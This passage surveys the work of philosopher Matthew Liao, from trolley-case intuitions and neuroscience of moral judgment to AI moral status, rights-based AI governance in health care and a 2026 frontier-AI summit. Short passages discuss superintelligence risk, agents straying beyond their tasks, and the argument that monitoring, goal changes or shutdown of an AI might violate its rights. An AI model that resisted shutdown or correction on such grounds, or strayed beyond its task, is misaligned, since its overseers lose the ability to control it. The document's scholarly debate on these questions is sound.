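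Liao himself relies on intuitions about cases in his 2012 paper on intentions. He argues that the cases Thomson, Frances Kamm and Thomas Scanlon use against him contain confounding factors, and that cleaner cases support his principle. Intuitions about these cleaner cases would need to pass the same test as intuitions about Loop.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt questions moral judgments well beyond one trolley case. In his social intuitionist model, most moral judgments come from quick intuition, and reasoning supplies a biased justification afterwards. If he is right, many of our moral judgments may lose their weight as evidence, however carefully we defend them. In *Bias and Reasoning*, which he posted in 2010, Liao accepts for the sake of argument that people have the tendencies Haidt describes, but denies that these are always biases. Agreeing with one's friends, for example, is a bias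 if the motive is to be liked, but if the friends are sensible and well informed, their agreement is also evidence. Similarly, someone with good grounds for a belief need not abandon it at the first counterargument.

Liao concludes only that it is premature to call moral reasoning biased, so Haidt can still reply. Even if deferring to friends can be reasonable, it would take experiments to find out whether people usually do it for good reasons.

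### Moral Brains and the case against deontology

*Moral Brains* (2016), a collection that Liao edited, addresses whether brain science can help decide between consequentialism and deontology. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene has made the most influential argument that it can. He and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas, and found that dilemmas like whether to push a man off a bridge produced more activity in regions associated with emotion than cases like Switch did. Greene concluded that typically deontological judgments come mostly from automatic emotional responses, and typically consequentialist ones from slower, deliberate reasoning.

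This alone favours neither theory, since an emotional response may be correct. In *Moral Brains*, Greene goes further and compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings work well in situations that evolution, culture or experience has prepared them for. It would be a miracle if they also worked well for problems nobody has faced before, such as those created by new technologies. Greene concludes that we should reason deliberately about such problems, and he thinks this will lead us towards consequentialism.

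Other contributors question nearly every part of this. James Woodward doubts that the contrast between emotion and cognition is sound, because brain regions that researchers label emotional also evaluate options in sophisticated ways. Stephen Darwall argues that Greene leaves out moral wrongness, which concerns what we can hold one another accountable for as well as which outcome is best. Guy Kahane holds that the brain data matter only as evidence about psychology, and that any conclusion about what we ought to do still needs an ethical premise. Julia Driver, herself a consequentialist, also sees limits to what Greene's model of the mind can establish.

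Kahane's point seems the most damaging to any claim that brain scans could settle the matter. We need an independent idea of the right answer in a situation, or at least of which features are morally irrelevant, before we can call an automatic response to it unreliable. Greene thinks it is irrelevant whether we kill someone up close or from a distance. Many deontologists agree, but say their intuition about Push is a response to someone being used as a means, and a scanner can't show whether that matters morally.

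In his own chapter, Liao argues that we should not understand intuitions as heuristics, meaning mental shortcuts that usually work but fail in predictable ways. If he is right, a critic can't dismiss deontological intuitions just by pointing to the known failings of shortcuts. The Loop study fits with this, since evidence that a particular intuition responds to something irrelevant, such as the order of the cases, can discredit that intuition without discrediting a whole moral theory.

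When Liao answered questions from the public on Reddit, many were about this dispute. He suggested to the Blog of the APA that this was partly because his publisher had made the book's introduction freely available.

### The move to AI

In the autumn of 2016, the same year *Moral Brains* came out, Liao co-organised a conference at NYU on the ethics of AI, where about thirty people spoke. The philosophers David Chalmers and Ned Block coordinated it through the university's Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness, according to Kaufman's Portuguese-language review of the book that followed, *Resenha do livro Ethics of artificial intelligence, de Matthew Liao* (2021).

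Much of the discussion was about AI that might one day exceed human abilities. In *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence*, Conn (2016) reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was more worried about mistakes people can make only once than about mistakes they can fix later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared AI to a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, thought such AI was still a very long way off.

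Liao's work in neuroethics and his work on AI share questions and collaborators, but this does not show that the first led to the second. Trolley cases appear in both, and Kamm, whose cases he had disputed, wrote for his AI volume about the use and abuse of trolley cases in the debate over self-driving cars. *Moral Brains* came out in the same year as the conference. Molly Crockett and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who both contributed to *Moral Brains*, were later among Liao's nineteen co-authors on *Computational ethics* (2022). His account of moral status, which allowed for any suitable physical basis, could have brought him to AI just as easily.

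*Computational ethics* comes closest to joining the two fields. It proposes a computational version of reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their considered judgments about cases with general principles and adjust both until they fit. It aims to help engineers build ethical AI and to describe human moral judgment in computational terms. The Loop study suggests one difficulty. If judgments depend on the order in which people see the cases, a system that learns from those judgments will also learn the distortion, unless someone corrects it.

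### *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*

The 2016 conference led to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which has seventeen chapters and an introduction by Liao. Twelve of its thirty contributors had spoken at the conference.

In the introduction, as Kaufman summarises it, Liao divides the problems into two groups. Human vulnerabilities arise because AI works well enough to manipulate people by learning about them, watch them through facial recognition, deceive them with fake videos and take their jobs. Machine learning vulnerabilities arise from the technology's limitations, such as biased results and decisions that nobody can explain. Kaufman's summary concentrates on these present harms and on moral status.

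The third part of the book covers long-term risks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses how to build systems that are more powerful than people but guaranteed to be beneficial. The philosopher Steve Petersen takes seriously the possibility that a superintelligence could exterminate us, and proposes that it should learn values similar to ours. Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor object that observing human behaviour reveals what people prefer, which may differ from what is right. They would prefer that researchers try to build machines with virtues.

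Kaufman recommended focusing on short- and medium-term problems and leaving the long term to science fiction. Now that AI agents can plan and act over many steps, that advice looks dated. Symons (2025), in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, is more generous and calls Liao's introduction excellent. He thinks many of the later chapters depend on unrealistic predictions, but he compares superintelligence to the state of nature in early modern political philosophy, a fable that helps people think about real institutions. His main complaint is that the part on near-term AI has no chapters on privacy, bias, fairness or trust, although the introduction covers far more ground than the rest of the book.

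### When would an AI have rights?

Liao's own chapter, *The Moral Status and Rights of Artificial Intelligence*, begins from the principle that beings with the same kind of intrinsic properties should have the same kind of moral status. On this principle, an AI that can feel pain should have the same status as other beings that feel pain, whatever it is made of. The same goes for AIs that are alive or conscious, have desires, or are rational or moral agents.

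*Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020), another chapter in the volume, starts from a similar idea. It argues that if one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another does not, there must be some relevant difference between them. This argument can stay neutral about which differences are relevant, whereas Liao specifically claims that an AI with the physical basis for moral agency has human-level status and is a rightholder, applying his earlier account of infants to machines.

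Suppose engineers copy the structure of a newborn's brain into a computer that would learn from experience as a baby does, but they haven't yet given it any experience. Like a newborn, it can't reason about right and wrong. On Liao's account it seems to be a rightholder already, and deleting it before its training begins would need as strong a justification as killing a child.

Now suppose that the engineers have only ordinary computer chips and an untrained neural network, whose connections have random strengths. With enough training, this system might also become a moral agent. If that makes it a rightholder, companies may violate rights whenever they discard an unused network. Liao could answer that the same network might have learned to forecast the weather, so it isn't yet a basis for moral agency in particular, whereas human genes direct the growth of a particular kind of brain. But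 children also need years of teaching, so he needs to distinguish training that develops what a system already has from training that adds something new, which is hard to do in machine learning.

A rightholding AI would share some rights with us, including rights to life, liberty and equal protection. Others would reflect its nature, such as a right to control its subjective rate of time, which Kaufman mentions. If someone made a conscious AI run a thousand times faster than a human mind, a day could feel to it like nearly three years, which would be a terrible way to punish it. Liao also considers people who want to become AIs. He discusses replacing the brain gradually as an alternative to emulating it, because an emulation might be only a copy, with the original person left behind or dead.

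He also considers how an AI could have higher moral status than humans. More intelligence or moral skill alone can't be enough if he is to keep his view that all human beings have equal status, since people differ in these respects too. Higher status would presumably require a kind of property that humans lack entirely, which is hard to assess without an example. The idea also conflicts with how philosophers usually speak. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* explains that they often describe ordinary adult humans as having "full" moral status, which suggests that no status is higher.

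### Well-being, agency and control

Liao's condition doesn't mention well-being, which is essential in other theories of rights. *AI As a Moral Right-Holder* defends the interest theory, on which AI systems can have rights only if they have interests or well-being, and holds that current systems have neither. Liao might reply that moral agency requires consciousness, so anything with the physical basis for moral agency also has the physical basis for consciousness. But an untrained system might have that basis without being conscious. Liao would then be giving rights to something that nobody can yet benefit or harm, which is close to Grau's earlier objection about the damaged lawnmower.

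Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI lacks genuine agency because it operates within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. That description fits today's more open-ended agents less well than older software. Even if it is correct, it doesn't settle whether AI has moral status on Liao's account, because infants have moral status and they lack moral agency too. Liao would need to know whether these systems have the physical basis for moral agency, and nobody has a test for that in a machine.

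This uncertainty could be dangerous. *Debatable AI Persons*, a post on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, warns that AI systems with full rights could gain enormous wealth and political influence, and that the risk to human survival would rise substantially if they could also pursue their aims without close monitoring. Schwitzgebel writes that morality might require us to accept this risk if the systems really are persons, but that it is much less clear that we should if they only might be. He considers intermediate options, such as rights like those of animals. Liao's theory is less helpful here because it states a condition for having rights but doesn't say how to treat a being that has, say, a one in ten chance of meeting it.

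Protecting humanity from AI can conflict with treating AI ethically, even without the uncertainty. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. The usual precautions against the threat to humanity include monitoring an AI, changing its goals and shutting it down. Doing these things to a human adult would violate rights to liberty and perhaps to life, which Liao would also give to an AI of human-level status.

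## Human rights and the governance of AI, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, Liao's work on AI has mostly concerned what the people who build and use AI systems owe to everyone else, drawing on his fundamental conditions approach to human rights. He has focused much less on any duties people might have to the systems themselves.

### Which principles are genuine?

In a 2023 paper on AI in health care, Liao notes that companies, governments and universities had already proposed more than 80 ethical frameworks for AI. Many repeat the four standard principles of medical ethics: respect patients' autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be just. Others add transparency or trust, and some organisations add principles of their own, such as Microsoft's "inclusiveness". Liao objects that these frameworks rarely explain why anyone should follow their recommendations rather than others, or how to apply them. A hospital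 told that AI must be trustworthy, for example, still doesn't know which systems to trust. Molbæk-Steensig and Scheinin (2025), in *Human rights and Artificial Intelligence in healthcare-related settings*, make a similar criticism from a legal perspective, calling the usual vocabulary of fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics rather vague.

Liao's remedy is to ask whether a recommendation protects one of the fundamental conditions. Autonomy meets this test because people can't pursue a good life without some control over its direction. Patients therefore have a right to enough information and time to decide about an AI tool, and to decide without coercion or exploitation. The principle of avoiding harm also meets the test, since injured people are less able to pursue the activities that make up a good life.

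Liao criticises "value alignment", the idea that AI systems should have goals and behaviour aligned with human values. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, recommends it for highly autonomous systems. Liao takes advocates of value alignment to mean that AI should learn values by observing people, and he objects that people's values differ and that some people admire racists. He would prefer AI that respects persons as ends in themselves. But his objection applies to one method of alignment more than to the goal. Respect for persons is itself a human value, so building an AI to show it would align the AI with at least one human value.

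He also defends the demand that AI decisions be explainable. Suppose a deep learning system, a neural network with many layers, predicts a 70 percent chance that a patient's tumour will become malignant within five years, but gives no reasons. Some writers think this hardly matters if the predictions are accurate, since doctors prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works. Liao replies that we have some idea of how drugs cause their effects, whereas deep learning finds only associations. He adds that researchers have fooled such systems by changing a single pixel in an image. His reply gives too little weight to clinical trials, which can show that a drug works before anyone knows the mechanism and can also be used to test diagnostic systems.

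Liao's derivations supply the justification he found missing elsewhere, but they offer less guidance on how much risk is too much. On his account, patients have a right against undue risk, and a developer still has to work out what counts as undue.

### The example of a smart pill

For developers, Liao sorts health care algorithms by whether they work inside or outside the body, and by whether they advise people or make decisions themselves.

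| | Advises people | Makes its own decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the body** | Type III: a biosensor that reports to a doctor | Type I: a smart pill or an advanced brain–computer interface |
| **Outside the body** | Type IV: an assistant for reading scans | Type II: an advanced robot surgeon |

A smart pill that selects which drugs to release and when might release the wrong drug, or the right one at the wrong time. Either mistake could damage processes such as circulation or digestion. This threatens what Liao calls basic health, the adequate functioning of the parts of the body that people need to think, choose and act. The patient has a right to basic health because it is a fundamental condition. Putting the pill inside someone also involves their right to bodily integrity. Because the pill releases drugs without human approval, a doctor may be unable to stop a mistake in time.

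Liao considers two ways to reduce these risks. The first is to hold the environment fixed, for example by restricting a robot surgeon to incisions and stitches it makes very accurately. This is hard for a pill, because the processes inside a body change constantly. The second is to hold the algorithm fixed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls an algorithm "locked" if it always gives the same result for the same input. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning, so its results may change. Liao recommends locking Types I, II and III, at least for now. Under what he calls staggered learning, the system could still learn in the background, and the developer could release a new locked version once people had checked what it had learned.

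The advice is sensible, but a regulator who wanted to test updates before patients receive them could reach it without any theory of rights. Locking an algorithm also preserves its mistakes. Liao himself describes one that Arkansas used to allocate home care to disabled people, which miscoded cerebral palsy and did not account for diabetes. Several people ended up in hospital after the state cut their hours.

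Waiting for checks also has a drawback, because patients' right to basic health is a reason to give them a better version soon. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* observes that discussions of AI and human rights generally focus on how rights can regulate AI. On Liao's theory, the right to basic health could also require a health service to provide AI.

Liao says least about Type IV. He writes that the considerations he identifies don't seem to apply there, though others might. Yet one of his most troubling examples is an algorithm that US hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care. It treated past spending as a measure of need, and so rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. The harm came from unequal treatment, without any device entering a patient's body.

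### Six questions about regulation

NYU lists a later paper by Liao, Katherine Cheung and Taylor Matalon, *A Human Rights Approach to AI and Digital Governance* (2025), whose title suggests that it extends the approach from health care to AI in general. Liao had sketched that extension in October 2023 at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a United Nations meeting on internet policy. In the captioned transcript, IGF's *International Cooperation for AI & Digital Governance* (2023), he works through six questions that he and his students had been studying. Liao, Haykel and colleagues later published the questions as the "5W1H" framework, named after their first letters, in *Navigating the Complexities of AI and Digital Governance* (2025).

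| Question | Options in the 2025 paper | Liao's own answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What should we regulate? | Data, algorithms, sectors or levels of risk | Anything that could affect human rights, after an impact assessment |
| Why? | Ethics, legal compliance, market failures or national interests | To protect and promote human rights |
| Who should do it? | Industry, government or the public | Everyone, including researchers and universities |
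| When? | Early in development, after release, or throughout | Throughout |
| Where? | Locally, nationally or internationally | At all three levels |
| How? | Hard or soft regulation | Through binding rules that people will actually follow |

In four of his answers, Liao effectively chooses every option. This is understandable if AI can threaten rights at any stage, but a regulator with a limited budget has to decide where to look first. When the audience asked about fragmented regulation, Liao said he liked the European Union's risk-based approach. AI in games might need little attention, and AI in medical devices much more. In practice, then, he uses human rights to determine which harms count and ranks them by risk.

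Liao thought enforcement would be the biggest challenge for a human rights framework, or for any other. Countries have a poor record of cooperating on climate change, and a government trying to win an AI race may feel it has to compromise on ethics. He took some encouragement from drug research and aviation, which combine innovation with strict rules. But regulators can test a drug for a particular disease, or an engine for a particular aircraft, more easily than they can test a general-purpose AI agent for everything its users might ask of it.

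An audience member who had worked on disarmament research at the UN asked how human rights as a moral framework differ from human rights law, with its established mechanisms and case law. Liao had two minutes to answer a whole round of questions and didn't address this one. The question matters a great deal for his approach. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that human rights offer AI governance international acceptance and mechanisms for oversight and accountability, but these advantages come from human rights law. Liao derives his list of rights from moral theory, and it departs from the Universal Declaration in places, for example by omitting paid holidays. Where the two lists agree, he can call on existing institutions, but they would be enforcing the treaties, while his theory would explain why the treaties are right.

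Liao and colleagues use the six questions to contrast the EU's comprehensive, risk-based AI Act with a fragmented American approach that varies by sector. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, the legal scholar Sangchul Park describes a case between the two, South Korea's AI Framework Act. The Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers AI across sectors and started out close to the European model. The government then came under pressure to recalibrate as AI spread quickly and other countries moved towards lighter regulation. The six questions are useful here because they separate how much a law covers from how strictly it binds. Liao was due to repeat the EU–US comparison in a talk at Oxford on 8 June 2026, according to the Blavatnik School of Government (2026).

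### NYU, KAIST and the 2026 summit

Liao's work on regulation has developed alongside a partnership between NYU and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) that began in 2022. On 21 September 2023, the two universities held a Digital Vision Forum at NYU, where South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, was among the speakers (US National Science Foundation [NSF], 2023). The universities' presidents also signed an agreement there for a research programme on the social impact of AI, headquartered at NYU, according to the student newspaper Washington Square News (2023).

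Liao moderated a panel at the forum with Urs Gasser, Shannon Vallor, Luciano Floridi, Stefaan Verhulst and Kyunghyun Cho. The Technical University of Munich describes the panel's subject as the "what, why, how, when, and by whom" of global AI governance. These questions make up most of the later framework.

The partners' largest event on governance was a summit on frontier AI, held in New York on 6 and 7 February 2026. It covered the most capable systems of the day, including agents that plan and act over many steps. About 60 people took part, including staff of Meta, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Anthropic. KAIST and the NYU Center for Bioethics had set up three working groups in December 2025, which drafted recommendations at the summit through discussion and voting, according to a KAIST news release (2026).

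The first group, on governance requirements, discussed closer monitoring of high-risk systems. The second, on institutional architecture, considered how to design oversight bodies based on models such as the FDA, the US aviation regulator and the boards that review research on human subjects. Liao had already used drugs and aviation as examples in 2023. The third group, on implementation, looked for tools and corporate standards that could work before international rules exist.

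Liao gave the opening address with Karin Pavese. KAIST's *NYU – KAIST AI Summit on Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that by the end participants agreed on the value of strong professional and oversight standards, shared responsibility and robust accountability, and described the international human rights framework as a critical foundation for governing frontier AI worldwide. Few people would object to these points. The organisers' accounts include neither the text of the recommendations nor the vote results, so readers can't tell whether the companies accepted anything that would cost them money.

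Ryanna, an attendee, reports in *Reflections from the KAIST–NYU AI Governance Summit* that one speaker objected to the word "frontier" because it presents AI development as a race, measured by unstable benchmarks. Participants also discussed how several AI systems, none of them high-risk alone, could do serious harm together. Ryanna writes that neither the EU's law nor South Korea's accounts for this.

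Combined harms are difficult for a theory of rights to handle, because a right normally gives its holder a complaint against somebody. Liao says that everyone shares responsibility for protecting human rights. That may be true, but an injured patient can't tell from it whom to hold to account.

About 450 people attended the closing public discussion, which Liao moderated. NYU School of Global Public Health's *Governance is a Grind* (2026) reports that the panel considered what governance frontier AI still lacks, what other countries can teach, and what is politically possible now. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah warned of "constitutive deskilling", in which people who keep deferring to AI lose the ability to think about what is valuable in their own lives.

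### "AI Ethics 2.0"

After the summit, Liao and the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby published an editorial, *AI Ethics 2.0*, in the July 2026 issue of the *American Journal of Bioethics*. They argue that the first wave of AI ethics focused on whether individual models were fair, transparent and respectful of privacy. They think frontier AI also needs institutions that oversee it continuously.

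They give four reasons. Frontier systems change after release, so a low-risk rating can go out of date. Agents act with less supervision over longer chains of steps, and may stray beyond their original task. Systems that share data and trigger one another's actions can create risks that none would create alone. Finally, the same system can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. This last problem isn't new. Liao had already raised the concern in his 2023 paper that skin-cancer algorithms trained mainly on light skin might do worse on darker skin, so the case for treating frontier AI differently rests more on the other three reasons.

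Liao and Blumenthal-Barby describe a system that Oxford University Hospitals is piloting, in which one agent summarises a cancer patient's records, a second determines the stage of the disease and a third drafts a treatment plan for the medical team to review. They also cite Hippocratic AI, a company whose voice agents telephone patients, and put its total so far at more than 115 million patient interactions.

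They also cite a study in *NEJM AI* in which 43 percent of surveyed health systems were piloting agents, but only 3 percent had moved them into live clinical work. They give no source for their other adoption figure, that 61 percent of health care technology executives are building or implementing agents or have a budget to do so. Since so few health systems have moved beyond pilots, most hospitals probably still have time to set up oversight before agents become routine.

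The evidence about doctors is more worrying. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby cite a systematic review, which they don't name, as finding that in 6 percent of cases clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for a computer's bad advice. They also cite a randomised crossover study in which clinicians at every level of expertise were vulnerable to deferring in this way. The 6 percent figure undermines the 2023 paper's assumption that people remain in control of algorithms that only advise them, though it doesn't show that the systems did more harm than good, because they may have corrected other mistakes. The Oxford system would fall under Type IV, the category that Liao had left out of his case for locking.

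Liao and Blumenthal-Barby ask for four things:

- Hospitals should set up standing AI governance bodies with ethical, clinical and technical expertise and the power to approve, suspend or withdraw a system.
- Hospitals should keep reviewing systems after approval, plan for incidents in advance and let clinicians report failures without penalty.
- Professional associations should require their members to show competence with AI.
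- Purchasing contracts should include transparency provisions, audit rights, a duty to report incidents and a clear division of liability.

### Can hospitals do it?

Liao and Blumenthal-Barby say that only 18 percent of health systems have an AI governance strategy for the whole organisation. A large teaching hospital could probably staff a standing body from its existing departments, but a small rural one might have nobody with the technical expertise. The editorial doesn't cover who would pay. Hospitals could share a body, as some already do with ethics committees, but its members would know less about each place where staff use the system.

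Contracts are probably the place to start, because a hospital can't review a supplier's changes if it doesn't know about them. But hospitals' bargaining power varies. Epic, which sells patient-record software and now AI agents, serves about 38 percent of US inpatient facilities, according to Liao and Blumenthal-Barby. A single hospital that depends on Epic for its records can hardly threaten to leave over an audit clause, but a group of hospitals or a regulator might get the clause.

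Liao and Blumenthal-Barby also warn that the average time taken to buy AI has fallen from 8.0 to 6.6 months. They take this to mean less time for ethical and clinical review, although some of the reduction may reflect less time spent on paperwork.

There is already some agreement about what competence to expect of health professionals. In *Principles for Responsible AI in Health Professions Education, Research, and Care*, 72 of 75 participants agreed that a new framework of ten principles set out those expectations clearly. Professional bodies would still have to turn the principles into requirements they can test.

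### What rights add, and what critics think they miss

The editorial doesn't mention human rights, only audit rights in contracts. Someone who cared solely about reducing injuries could accept all four of its proposals, so the case for rights theory has to rest on other grounds.

Liao's theory mainly contributes a focus on who bears the risk. Ordinary risk regulation can approve a system because its total benefits exceed its total harms. On Liao's view, claims that aren't based on rights typically can't override a right, so a hospital couldn't justify a diagnostic tool that endangers darker-skinned patients on the grounds that it saves money. The theory gives less guidance when rights conflict, as when the same tool saves many other patients, who also have a right to basic health.

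Critics object that human rights are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract to guide AI governance. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha lists these objections and rejects all four. *Global governance of AI cultural values and human rights* (2025) takes the first more seriously and examines the problems that arise when rights-based approaches conflict with local norms. For example, history and culture affect what people expect of privacy. At the 2023 forum, Liao's KAIST colleague Dasom Lee described a planned joint project with NYU to survey how people in different regions understand it. Liao could reply that a right can have the same aim everywhere while the means vary, as he argued about education and cave dwellers. This reply works if people disagree about how to protect privacy, but not if they disagree about how much it matters.

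The charge of individualism is especially relevant to medicine. *Regulating AI in Mental Health* recounts the feminist criticism that legal rights assume a separate, autonomous self, and proposes an ethics of care, which starts from relationships and dependence. An article co-written by Tamar Tavory and described by Bar-Ilan University makes a related point about AI that deals directly with patients. Such a system may reassure a frightened person or affect whether that person seeks human help. Giving notice and protecting privacy don't address the resulting trust and dependence.

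Liao is better equipped than most defenders of rights to ask whether lonely patients have a claim to human company that a friendly voice agent can't satisfy, because his theory already makes room for personal relationships and for a child's right to be loved. But when he derives patients' rights in the 2023 paper, he concentrates on information, consent and protection from physical harm.

Outside the debate about AI, Liao has also worked on conflicts between strong and weak moral claims. Most people would save one life before removing any number of liver spots, yet would also save a larger group over a smaller one when everyone's life is at stake. In a 2024 paper listed by NYU, he and J. E. Lim defend this mixed view, known as limited aggregation, by placing a fixed threshold between kinds of claims. Earlier versions compared the strengths of competing claims, which critics argued led to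 inconsistent choices. His other recent papers include a 2023 response to anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence, and a 2026 study of how distorted confidence makes it hard to recover from addiction.
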